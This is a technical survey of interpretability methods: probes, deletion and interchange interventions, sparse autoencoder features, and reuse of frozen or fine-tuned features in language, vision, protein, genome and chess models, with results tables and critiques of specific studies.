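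| Deleted property | Probe accuracy (guessing commonest label) | Directions deleted | Hidden words correct, random deletion | Hidden words correct, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine labels | 78.3% (13.2%) | 675 | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse labels | 84.4% (31.8%) | 240 | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Type of name | 90.7% (86.1%) | 95 | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% (59.3%) | 35 | 57.5% | 56.9% |
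| End of a phrase | 83.2% (58.5%) | 52 | 57.3% | 56.2% |

BERT depends on something in the part-of-speech directions. Phrase boundaries are about as easy to decode as coarse parts of speech, but deleting them lowered BERT's accuracy by less than two points. When the words were visible instead of hidden, deleting the boundaries raised accuracy slightly. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one.

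To delete coarse parts of speech, the method removed 240 of BERT's 768 directions, and probably other information with them. As a check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tag back and retrained the word predictor, which then got 66.5% of hidden words right. This test is lenient because the correct tag is a hint about the hidden word that BERT never had before. For labels of grammatical dependency, the procedure removed so much that random deletion did exactly the same damage, so the result can't show whether BERT uses dependencies.

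The method also deletes only information that a linear classifier can find. Using it to delete whether pieces are black or white from Othello-GPT would have left the distinction between "mine" and "yours" largely intact.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

Replacing a value gives a more precise test than deleting it, because the experimenter can predict the new output. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, then copies part of the source's activations into the base run. If the copied part holds a variable, the network should produce the output it would give for the base input with that variable set to its value from the source input.

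Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that reports whether two inputs are both 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If h₁ represented the first input, copying it should change the answer to "true". In fact h₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60, the sum reaches only 1.54, and the answer stays "false".

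The first input is still there, along a direction that mixes the two neurons. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equals x₂. Copying the first combination and keeping the second brings the sum to 1.88, so the answer becomes "true". For a direction v of length one, the swap is

a′ = a_base + (vᵀa_source − vᵀa_base)v.

In a large network, nobody knows the right direction in advance, so Geiger and colleagues' Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) searches for it. The experimenter writes down an algorithm that might describe the network and uses it to work out the correct answer after each swap. She then starts with a random rotation of the activations, swaps the first few rotated coordinates, rotates back and runs the remaining layers. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as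 possible. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the answers match. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all the interventions have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. The experimenter has to choose how many coordinates to swap, although a later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this too.

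Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network trained to compare two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. In the first layer, DAS found directions for "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches" with a score of up to 1.00. Aligning the same variables with individual neurons scored at most 0.73. A second search, within the directions for the left pair, found no sign of which object came first (0.51, where chance is 0.5). Those directions apparently encoded whether the objects matched without retaining their identities.

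A BERT model gave a different result. Geiger and colleagues used sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and looked for a variable recording whether the first word implies the second. DAS found one with a score of 1.00. But the second search split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word (0.97 to 0.98). BERT had probably stored the two words side by side and worked out the relation later. The swaps behaved exactly as swaps of the relation should, so a perfect score did not settle which variable the network held. That matters for reuse, because a new task could read a stored relation directly but would have to compute it again from two words. (These are the best scores of three runs, on the data that Geiger and colleagues used to fit the rotations.)

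### Why an unpenalised probe finds unused directions

DAS chooses a direction by its effect on the output, while a probe chooses one by how well it predicts the variable. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, a 2026 workshop paper, Emneby, Yocum and Allen compared the two and found that the result depends heavily on whether the probe penalizes large weights, as ridge regression does.

Their explanation starts from the principal components of the activations, a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Subtract the averages, so that everything is centred on zero. Let zⱼ be example j's coordinate along one component and fⱼ its value of the target. Because the components are uncorrelated, the squared error has no terms that mix their weights, and each weight w minimises its own sum:

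Σⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives wΣzⱼ² + λw = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of examples n then gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where σ² is the variance along the component and cov is its covariance with the target. Ordinary least squares, the plain probe, is the case λ = 0.

Even if a component has no true link to the target, their covariance in a sample of n examples will not be exactly zero. Its typical size is σσ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. The plain probe divides this by σ², so the typical weight is σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. With ridge regression, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so the weight shrinks towards zero instead.

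Take 8,000 examples and a target with a variance of one. The table compares a quiet, unrelated component (σ = 0.01) with a component that is informative (σ = 2, with a correlation of 0.5 with the target):

| Component | Covariance | Plain weight | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet and unrelated | about 0.00011 | about 1.1 | about 0.00009 |
| Informative | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The plain probe gives the useless component more than four times the weight of the useful one. This hardly hurts its predictions, because a weight of 1.1 on a coordinate of about 0.01 changes the prediction by only about 0.01. It even helps a little on the examples used for fitting. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations per layer, so a plain probe fitted to 8,000 examples could explain about half the variance, on those examples, of a target unrelated to the activations. But the probe's direction points mostly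 along components that vary little, so an edit in that direction changes little that the network uses.

### Belief states and birth years

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. One was Shai and colleagues' small transformer for Mess3, the process with three hidden states. Shai and colleagues had decoded its beliefs with an unpenalised regression but had not edited them. Emneby and colleagues moved the activations towards chosen beliefs and compared the network's next-token probabilities with the correct ones for those beliefs.

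The other network was Llama-2-7B, which had to continue sentences of the form "[name] was born in 19". The probes predicted the person's true birth year from the last token of the name at layer 8. Emneby and colleagues swapped the coordinate along the probe's direction between two people. They then compared the decade digit that the model predicted, averaged over its probabilities, with the source person's true decade. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference:

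| Network | Method | Decoding loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Plain probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Plain probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
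| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | – |

On both networks, the plain probe decoded best but was useless for editing. On birth years, its loss of 13.7 was the same as with no edit. The ridge probe, which was trained only to decode, ended up within 26° of the direction that DAS selected for its effects. That is close, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular.

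High variance alone does not explain the ridge probe's success. On Llama-2-7B, the component with the most variance had about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction, but the ridge probe gave it little weight. The plain probe's many low-variance components were not useful even in combination. When Emneby and colleagues restricted DAS to the 100 components with the largest plain-probe weights, it found no direction that affected the predicted decade.

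The main weakness is that they fitted and scored the probes on the same data. They also chose λ from about a dozen values by its intervention loss. In one check with a fifth of the data held out, the plain birth-year probe's decoding loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's barely changed (0.27 to 0.28). Ordinary held-out testing would therefore have revealed the problem for birth years, but not on Mess3, where the plain probe still decoded new sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe even though edits along its directions had almost no effect.

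The Mess3 result supports the claim that the network's beliefs drive its predictions, but the test is easy to pass. The edits came at the final normalisation step, after which the network does little more than turn 64 activations into scores for three tokens. At that point, changes along almost any direction outside a single plane can't affect the predictions. The experiment therefore cannot show that the network uses its current belief to compute the next one.

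Control over birth years was also far from complete. A loss of 7.1 means the predicted decade was typically off by about 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without an edit. Some of that error may come from people whose birth years the model hasn't learned, since the correct answers came from a database. Still, anyone who wants to edit along a regression probe's direction should probably penalise large weights and choose the penalty by testing how well the edits work.

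### What a truth probe weights and what the model uses

The derivation covers regression on a continuous target, whereas *Decodability is Not Causality*, by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, examines a probe that classifies statements as true or false. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements wrongly and took a direction at layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Deleting the whole direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the model does use it to some extent.

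To see what carried this effect, they split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder that had a dictionary of 16,384 directions. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. The top 16 features in the two rankings had only two in common, and the top 100 had 12. They then deleted sets of 16 features:

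| Deleted features | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Those contributing most to the probe's output, allowing for how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Those to which the model is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Deleting the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's output three times as far as deleting the ones high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. The size of the deletion cannot explain the smaller effect on answers, because the aligned features made up more of the activation vector (13.9% of its length against 5.7%). The features that a probe weights most heavily are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses. The top row of the table shows that the probe can still help find the features the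 model uses if one also considers how active each feature is.

It is less clear what the effective features represent. In one test, deleting the features high in both rankings changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the deletion did not make the model honest. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as evidence of causal control, but the same pattern could appear if the features simply favoured the word "True", whatever the statement. Their main results come from one model and one layer.

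### Where in the network an edit works

An edit can fail because it is made at the wrong layer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested models trained on both images and text. For each model, they took the difference between its average vectors for text and for images, then removed that direction while the model answered text-only questions.

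In Chameleon-7B, deleting the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points and raised it on Boolean logic by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. The same deletion at layer 20 left navigation almost unchanged (+0.8 points), so someone who had tried only that layer could have concluded that the model never used the direction. In this model, decoding was also best at the layer where deletion did the most harm, but Baldwin's swaps of whole Othello boards showed that the two don't always coincide.

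BAGEL, another model in the study, has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. A probe confined to a single direction from the understanding pathway reached an accuracy of 0.73, well above probes confined to random directions. Deleting that direction did no particular harm to spatial tasks. Deleting 16 directions from the same pathway lowered performance by 32.3 points on the control tasks and 19.7 on the spatial ones. The spatial information seems to share those directions with much else that the model needs, in which case deletion cannot isolate it.

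A deletion can also have no effect because the network has another copy of the information or repairs the damage. In Othello-GPT, Baldwin saw later layers repair a board that his edits had disturbed. Zhang and colleagues found that deletions in the early and late layers of the model Emu3 hurt the same tasks by similar amounts, which suggested two copies of the same information. But the late effect vanished when they recomputed the direction from real photographs, so the second copy is doubtful. Since deleting a variable may change nothing even when the network uses it, a null result is weaker evidence than a specific, predicted change in the output.

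### When a successful edit misleads

Even an edit that has the predicted effect can mislead, because it may create activations that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations for one class lie within a circle of radius r, with one input at (r, 0) from the centre and another at (0, r). Combining the first input's first coordinate with the second input's second coordinate gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that swapping coordinates must eventually produce a point outside any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also found unnatural activations with all three methods they tested, including a version of DAS.

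An edit that makes activations unnatural does no harm to the test if later layers ignore the unnatural part. For example, adding a vector v to the input of a layer with weights W changes nothing when Wv = 0. The edit is a problem when it sets off a computation that the network never normally performs. Grant and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues showing how this can happen with DAS. For example, one activation, z, might track birth year but have no effect on the output, while a second activation is the same for every real input but would change the output if it moved. Swapping two people's coordinates along the diagonal between these activations moves each activation by half the difference between the two people's values of z. The change in the second activation alters the predicted year, so the swap seems to show that the network uses z, although it doesn't.

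Emneby and colleagues point out that their swaps copy only values found in the source person's activations. The swap in this example does the same, so that precaution reduces the risk but can't remove it. Their ridge probe offers better protection. A component that never varies has zero covariance with the target, so the ridge formula gives it zero weight and an edit along the ridge direction can't move it. DAS has no such safeguard, and some of its small advantage over the ridge probe could come from effects of this kind.

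The search can also be too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation in DAS with an arbitrary reversible function. They proved that some such function will align any network with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that the activations still distinguish every input from every other. Roughly speaking, a powerful enough function can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and output new activations that produce that answer. The function can therefore implement the algorithm even if the network does not.

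Their experiments support this. With nonlinear functions, they scored 100% on language models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task, which is to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Sutter and colleagues note that restricting the search to linear functions avoids the problem but misses any variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, and they know of no principled way to choose how much to restrict the functions. Linear searches can also score above chance on untrained networks. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with 16 inputs, they scored no better than chance on small ones, but the score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. An untrained copy of the network is therefore as useful a control for DAS as it is for probes. Such a comparison can still detect an effect of training, since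 Sutter and colleagues found that simpler functions were enough for a perfect score as training went on.

### Use in one task

Most of these experiments test a variable on one narrow task. BERT filled in words and the Mess3 network predicted the next token, which is what each was trained to do. The birth-year edits changed Llama's answer to one kind of sentence, which must be common in its training text.

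The study of image-trained models goes further, because deleting one direction hurt several kinds of spatial reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also report that deleting Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, had little effect, and conclude that training on images introduced the structure that Chameleon uses for text. That would be a case of reuse. But directions in two networks need not correspond unless one was trained starting from the other, so the comparison with LLaMA is weak. And because Chameleon trained on both text and images, it may have learned to use the direction for both at the same time.

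As with longitude, showing that Llama can reuse its representation of birth year would require edits that work in a new task. An edit that changes the digit Llama predicts after "was born in 19" might not even change its answer about which of two people is older, because the model may answer that question without using the edited representation.

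## Frozen features put to new uses in vision, biology and chess

A probe can produce depth maps or gene annotations from the features of a network that was trained for something else. People who build such probes want them to be useful, so they compare them with the best specialist systems available. This is often a harder test than the baselines in probing studies. It doesn't test what the network itself can do, because the probe performs the new task and the network runs exactly as before.

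### Depth and shape in image models

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on unlabeled photographs. Roughly, the network learns to produce matching representations for different crops of the same photograph and to predict the representations of hidden patches. The loss includes no term for how far objects are from the camera.

The usual test for depth uses a simple readout. In *DINOv2* (2023), the report on the previous model, the readout joins the frozen network's vector for each small image patch to a vector that summarises the whole image. One linear layer then scores 256 equal ranges of depth, and the prediction is an average of the ranges weighted by their scores. A readout fitted to one set of indoor scenes, NYU, also worked fairly well on a different set without refitting.

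A linear readout on DINOv3's frozen patch features estimated depth with a root-mean-square error of 0.309 metres on NYU and 2.346 metres on KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) lists lower errors, 0.212 and 1.794 metres, for depth estimators built on DINOv3-L, a much smaller version of the model. But these estimators add about 40 million parameters to the image model's 300 million, and the added parameters can do much of the depth estimation. Even "frozen" systems can have large trained parts; in one of DINOv2's tests, a third of the system's weights were trainable.

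Siméoni and colleagues designed the training partly with depth in mind, although the loss contained no depth labels. When large models of this kind trained for a long time, their patch vectors deteriorated, because recognising what a picture shows can conflict with preserving local detail. The researchers wanted patch vectors that would suit geometric tasks such as depth estimation, so they added a training phase, Gram anchoring, that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier state of the network.

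The geometry is also less complete than the depth scores suggest. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) tested frozen features for depth, surface orientation, and correspondence (finding the same physical point in two pictures). Most models encoded depth and orientation, but models trained on images and text were the notable exception. The features were not consistent across views. A network can encode that a surface faces left in one picture without representing the object in a way that stays the same when the camera moves.

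*Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) modifies vision foundation models so that they process several views of a scene together. Unlike the originals, the modified models located matching points with low error even between extreme viewing angles. The paper also froze the modified models and trained a readout to predict surface orientations in a frame of reference shared by all views. It claims that the readout only extracts geometry already in the features, but this is doubtful because the readout combines the views through self-attention and could do some of the alignment itself. In any case, the consistency across views came from a modification made for that purpose, not from the original training.

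### Contacts between the residues of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. ESM-2 is a language model trained to fill in hidden residues in these chains. That training included no protein structures. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) tested how well ESM-2 can be used to predict which residues end up close together when the chain folds.

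Evolution provides a clue to these contacts. If two residues touch, a mutation in one may do less harm when the other changes to match. Across related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to vary together. A standard linear model estimates this pattern from an alignment of a protein's relatives. To extract the same kind of pattern from ESM-2, Zhang and colleagues changed each residue to each of the 20 possible types and recorded how the model's scores changed at every position. If J(i, a, j, b) is the change in the score for residue type b at position j after position i becomes type a, the strength of the link between the positions is

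c(i, j) = √( Σₐ Σ_b J(i, a, j, b)² ),

before a correction for positions that have strong links to everything. For a protein of 300 residues, this takes 6,000 altered copies.

They tested 1,431 proteins, counting two residues as a long-range contact if they were within 10 ångströms of each other (a billionth of a metre) but more than 24 places apart in the chain. For a chain of length L, precision is the share of the L/2 most confident predictions that were right:

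| Method | Fitted to known structures? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model of the protein's relatives | No | 0.67 |
| Changes in ESM-2's output | No | 0.80 |
| Readout from ESM-2's attention matrices | Yes | 0.87 |

The method in the middle row is unusual because it needs no labels or activations. Like Richens and colleagues' method for agents, it relies only on behaviour. It shows that ESM-2 uses the dependence between touching residues when it predicts residues, whereas the depth readouts show only that depth can be decoded.

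Zhang and colleagues argue that ESM-2 gets this result from stored evolutionary statistics and has not learned the physics of folding. Its accuracy rises with the number of similar sequences in the training set, which learned physics would not explain. The benchmark favours ESM-2 because every protein in it has an alignment of more than 1,000 sequences. The precision of 0.80 is therefore a poor guide to its precision on proteins with few known relatives.

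Zhang and colleagues found further evidence in 18 isoforms, variants that arise when a cell splices the same gene differently. One variant of human myoglobin lacks two of the protein's helices. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, gave the remaining part almost the same shape it has in the complete protein, with an average deviation of 0.81 ångströms. That shape exposes water-repelling residues that the missing helices would have covered, so the real fragment is probably unfolded or folded differently. AlphaFold2, which was trained on known structures and uses alignments, made the same apparent mistake. The researchers had no experimental structures of the variants, so the error is likely but not proven.

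ESM-2 could memorise protein families by storing each family's contacts as a whole, or by storing smaller patterns that several families share. To test this, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein except two touching stretches of 11 residues, then revealed more of it. Residues next to the two stretches restored the predicted contact 2.5 to 3 times as effectively as residues revealed at random. In one starch-binding protein, the model did not predict the contact with 13 neighbouring residues visible on each side, but predicted it fully with 14. This suggests that the model looks up pairs of local patterns, although Zhang and colleagues do not rule out that it also stores whole folds.

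A rough storage calculation supports the same conclusion. A complete table of pairwise preferences for 20,000 families, each 256 residues long, would need about 261 billion numbers. Keeping only the likely contacts reduces this to about 4 billion, and ESM-2's improvement tapers off at around 3 billion parameters. Networks don't store one table entry per parameter, so the match is only weak evidence. But if the model stores pairs of patterns that families share, it would have a modest form of general knowledge, because it could apply them to a new protein made of familiar parts.

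### Annotations in a genome model

Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on 9.3 trillion letters of unannotated genomes from all domains of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues fitted a classifier to its activations to predict whether each letter of DNA belongs to an exon, a part of a gene that the cell keeps when it splices the gene's transcript. They tested the classifier on eight species left out of its training and compared it with classifiers built on two other genome models. Evo 2 itself may have seen the genomes of those species or their close relatives, so this is more a test of the classifier than of Evo 2.

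Other annotations came from a sparse autoencoder. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks, describes training one on layer 26 of 32 in the smaller Evo 2 model. The researchers used biological labels only after training, when they matched the resulting features to known annotations. Some features matched protein-coding regions and helices in the encoded proteins, and another matched prophages, viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes.

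An independent benchmark, *LAMBDA*, tested the prophage feature on new genomes and found it unreliable on individual ones. In some, it cleanly marked the prophage regions, while in others it gave a noisy signal or was active elsewhere. After a clustering step, the single feature did nearly as well on average as a purpose-built neural network classifier on Evo 2, scoring 0.636 against 0.680 on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The first version of the Evo 2 paper claimed that the model "autonomously learns" biological features. The later version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, claims only "representations associated with" them, which fits this result better.

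Evo 2 also allows an unusually direct test of how much a model's results depend on its training data. For safety reasons, its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Brixi and colleagues then compared the probabilities that Evo 2 assigns to mutated proteins with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins work. The two correlated for bacterial and human proteins, but not at all for proteins from viruses that infect humans. If Evo 2 had learned how proteins function in general, the two should have correlated at least weakly for these viral proteins, since they obey the same chemistry.

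### AlphaZero's concepts and four grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts in its activations (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans did not already have and tried to teach them to people (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

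They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations. For each step t, let z⁺ₜ be the activations along the continuation it chose and z⁻ₜ those along one it rejected. A concept is then the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries for which

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step,

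or the reverse if the plan is to avoid something. (A vector of zeros would satisfy this, so in practice the method needs some further condition.) Other positions that meet the same inequalities serve as examples of the concept.

Most of these vectors were not useful. For each concept, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the concept's example positions and trained it on some of them. They kept the concept if this training improved play on the other examples more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. Requiring that the earlier version rarely choose the right moves before training removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test then removed 27.1% of those left, keeping only vectors that were easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games.

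Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
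| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached in one move. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster, who moved the bishop straight to the final square, solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

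Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11 puzzles, so eight gains, three ties and two losses give a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors, which is encouraging but much less decisive than the reported error suggests.

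A bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, as the student network did. The lessons may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though Schut and colleagues, who acknowledge this, think such experienced players already do. The players also saw only puzzles chosen using the concept vectors, along with AlphaZero's analysis, and may have learned mostly from the analysis.

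In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also tested whether AlphaZero uses such vectors. Pushing its activations towards a known strategic theme could improve its moves in puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that AlphaZero uses the vectors for themes that people had labelled, but not that it uses those for the newly discovered concepts.

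### How far the new uses are from the training target

The task in the chess study was hardly new, since the grandmasters had to choose good moves, which is what AlphaZero learned to do. Predicting protein contacts is also fairly close to the training target, because knowing which residues vary together helps a model fill in a hidden one. Finding exons is similar, because coding DNA has a pattern that repeats every three letters, which helps a model predict the next letter. Of the successful cases, estimating depth is probably the furthest from the training target, and there the researchers adjusted the training to preserve the kind of information it needs.

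Errors in metres can't be compared with solved puzzles, so it is impossible to say across these fields whether scores fall as tasks get further from the training task. Within a field, they sometimes do. Image models do well on depth in a single view but worse when the features must agree across views. ESM-2 predicts contacts well in large protein families, but the structure predictor built on it seems to fail when a missing piece of a protein changes how the rest should fold. Evo 2's failure on human viruses is different because the task stayed the same and only the data were unfamiliar.

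A lower training loss does not necessarily bring better results on a new use, which suggests that the loss does not reward everything the new use needs. *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE* (2019) found this for protein models. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tested models of molecules on 36 tasks. The models' training loss fell steadily with more data. Task results usually improved as the training set grew from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens, but levelled off or got worse at 5.3 billion.

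*An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) cites a 2019 result that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, also tended to transfer better, but argues that success can depend on how the new task relates to the old one. *ProteomeLM* (Malbranke, Zalaffi and Bitbol, 2026) gives an example of fairly distant reuse. Its model processes all the proteins of a species together, and the resulting representations improved supervised predictions of which genes an organism cannot live without. Those predictions still required labelled examples of such genes.

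## Fine-tuning experiments: whether a trained network carries its world over to new tasks

Fine-tuning trains the network itself to perform a new task, instead of training a readout on its frozen features. The experimenter continues updating the network's weights on data from the new task, then tests the network on new inputs. A network that represents its world in a reusable form should need few examples, because it only has to learn how the new answers depend on variables it already represents.

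### The inductive bias probe

Many functions fit any small dataset, so a learner's predictions for new inputs depend on its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to settle on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for a world model by measuring this bias. Someone who knows Othello and sees 100 labelled lists of moves would probably guess that the label depends on the board, and give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board. A network that carries its representation of the board over to new tasks should do the same.

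The experimenter first assumes that each input x has a state φ(x), such as the board after a list of moves. She then makes up a small dataset D in which the label depends only on the state, fine-tunes a copy of the network on it, and records the copy's predictions m̂_D(x) for other inputs. She repeats this with many such datasets, starting from the original network each time, and checks which inputs receive the same prediction. She does not score accuracy, because a small dataset does not determine the labels of most other states.

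For labels of 0 or 1, this gives two scores. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

R-IB = P( m̂_D(x) = m̂_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ),

and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

D-IB = 1 − P( m̂_D(x) = m̂_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ),

where the probabilities are over random datasets and random pairs of inputs. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ share one state, x₃ and x₄ share another, and the experimenter tries four datasets:

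| Dataset | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75, and D-IB is 8/16, or 0.5. A learner that based every prediction on the state would have an R-IB of 1 but an expected D-IB of only 0.5, because two randomly labeled states share a label half the time. The learner in the table therefore tells the two states apart as often as it should, but it sometimes gives different answers for the same state. The test needs both scores because a learner that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero.

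For labels that are not binary, Vafa and colleagues measure how well the prediction for one input can be guessed from the prediction for another:

Î(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ ℓ( h(m̂_D(x)), m̂_D(x′) ) ],

where ℓ is a loss such as squared error and h is a simple function that turns one prediction into a guess at the other. They compute the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input and trains on the same datasets. If the network extrapolates from the state, its values should match the oracle's.

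### Othello and a walk along a line

Their simplest test world is a line of up to five positions. The input is a list of steps left, steps right and pauses, and the state is the current position. For Othello, they used 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders, which makes it harder for a network to pass just by noticing that two lists contain the same moves. In both worlds, they gave each state a random label and fine-tuned separately on each of 100 datasets of 100 examples.

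They tested transformers, two kinds of recurrent network (RNN and LSTM) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). All but the transformer carry a running summary forward from step to step. Before fine-tuning, at least 99% of every network's top predictions were legal moves. For comparison, they also fine-tuned networks with random starting weights. Each pair of numbers gives the network with random starting weights first and the pretrained one second:

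| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB | Accuracy on which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 75.5% / 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.46 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.92 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 78.6% / 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.27 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.62 | 75.4% / 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.26 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.68 | 0.93 / 0.73 | 81.6% / 93.7% |
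| Mamba-2 | 0.24 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.69 | 82.1% / 97.0% |

(Vafa and colleagues rescaled the published R-IB and D-IB so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, so these values can't be compared with the raw ones in the worked example.)

On a line with five positions, pretraining helped most networks, though the pretrained transformer did worst of the five networks. Scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. On Othello, pretraining lowered D-IB for every network and did not change the transformer's R-IB. The pretrained transformer still often gave different answers for two orders of moves that led to the same board.

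The low D-IB is weaker evidence than the R-IB. Random labels have no pattern, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two boards with nothing in common. A network that represents similar boards with similar activations will tend to give them the same label, which lowers its D-IB. But treating similar boards alike works well for most real questions about a board. Zhang, Chen and Chen's theorem about many tasks requires a related assumption, that tasks are simple functions of the latent variables.

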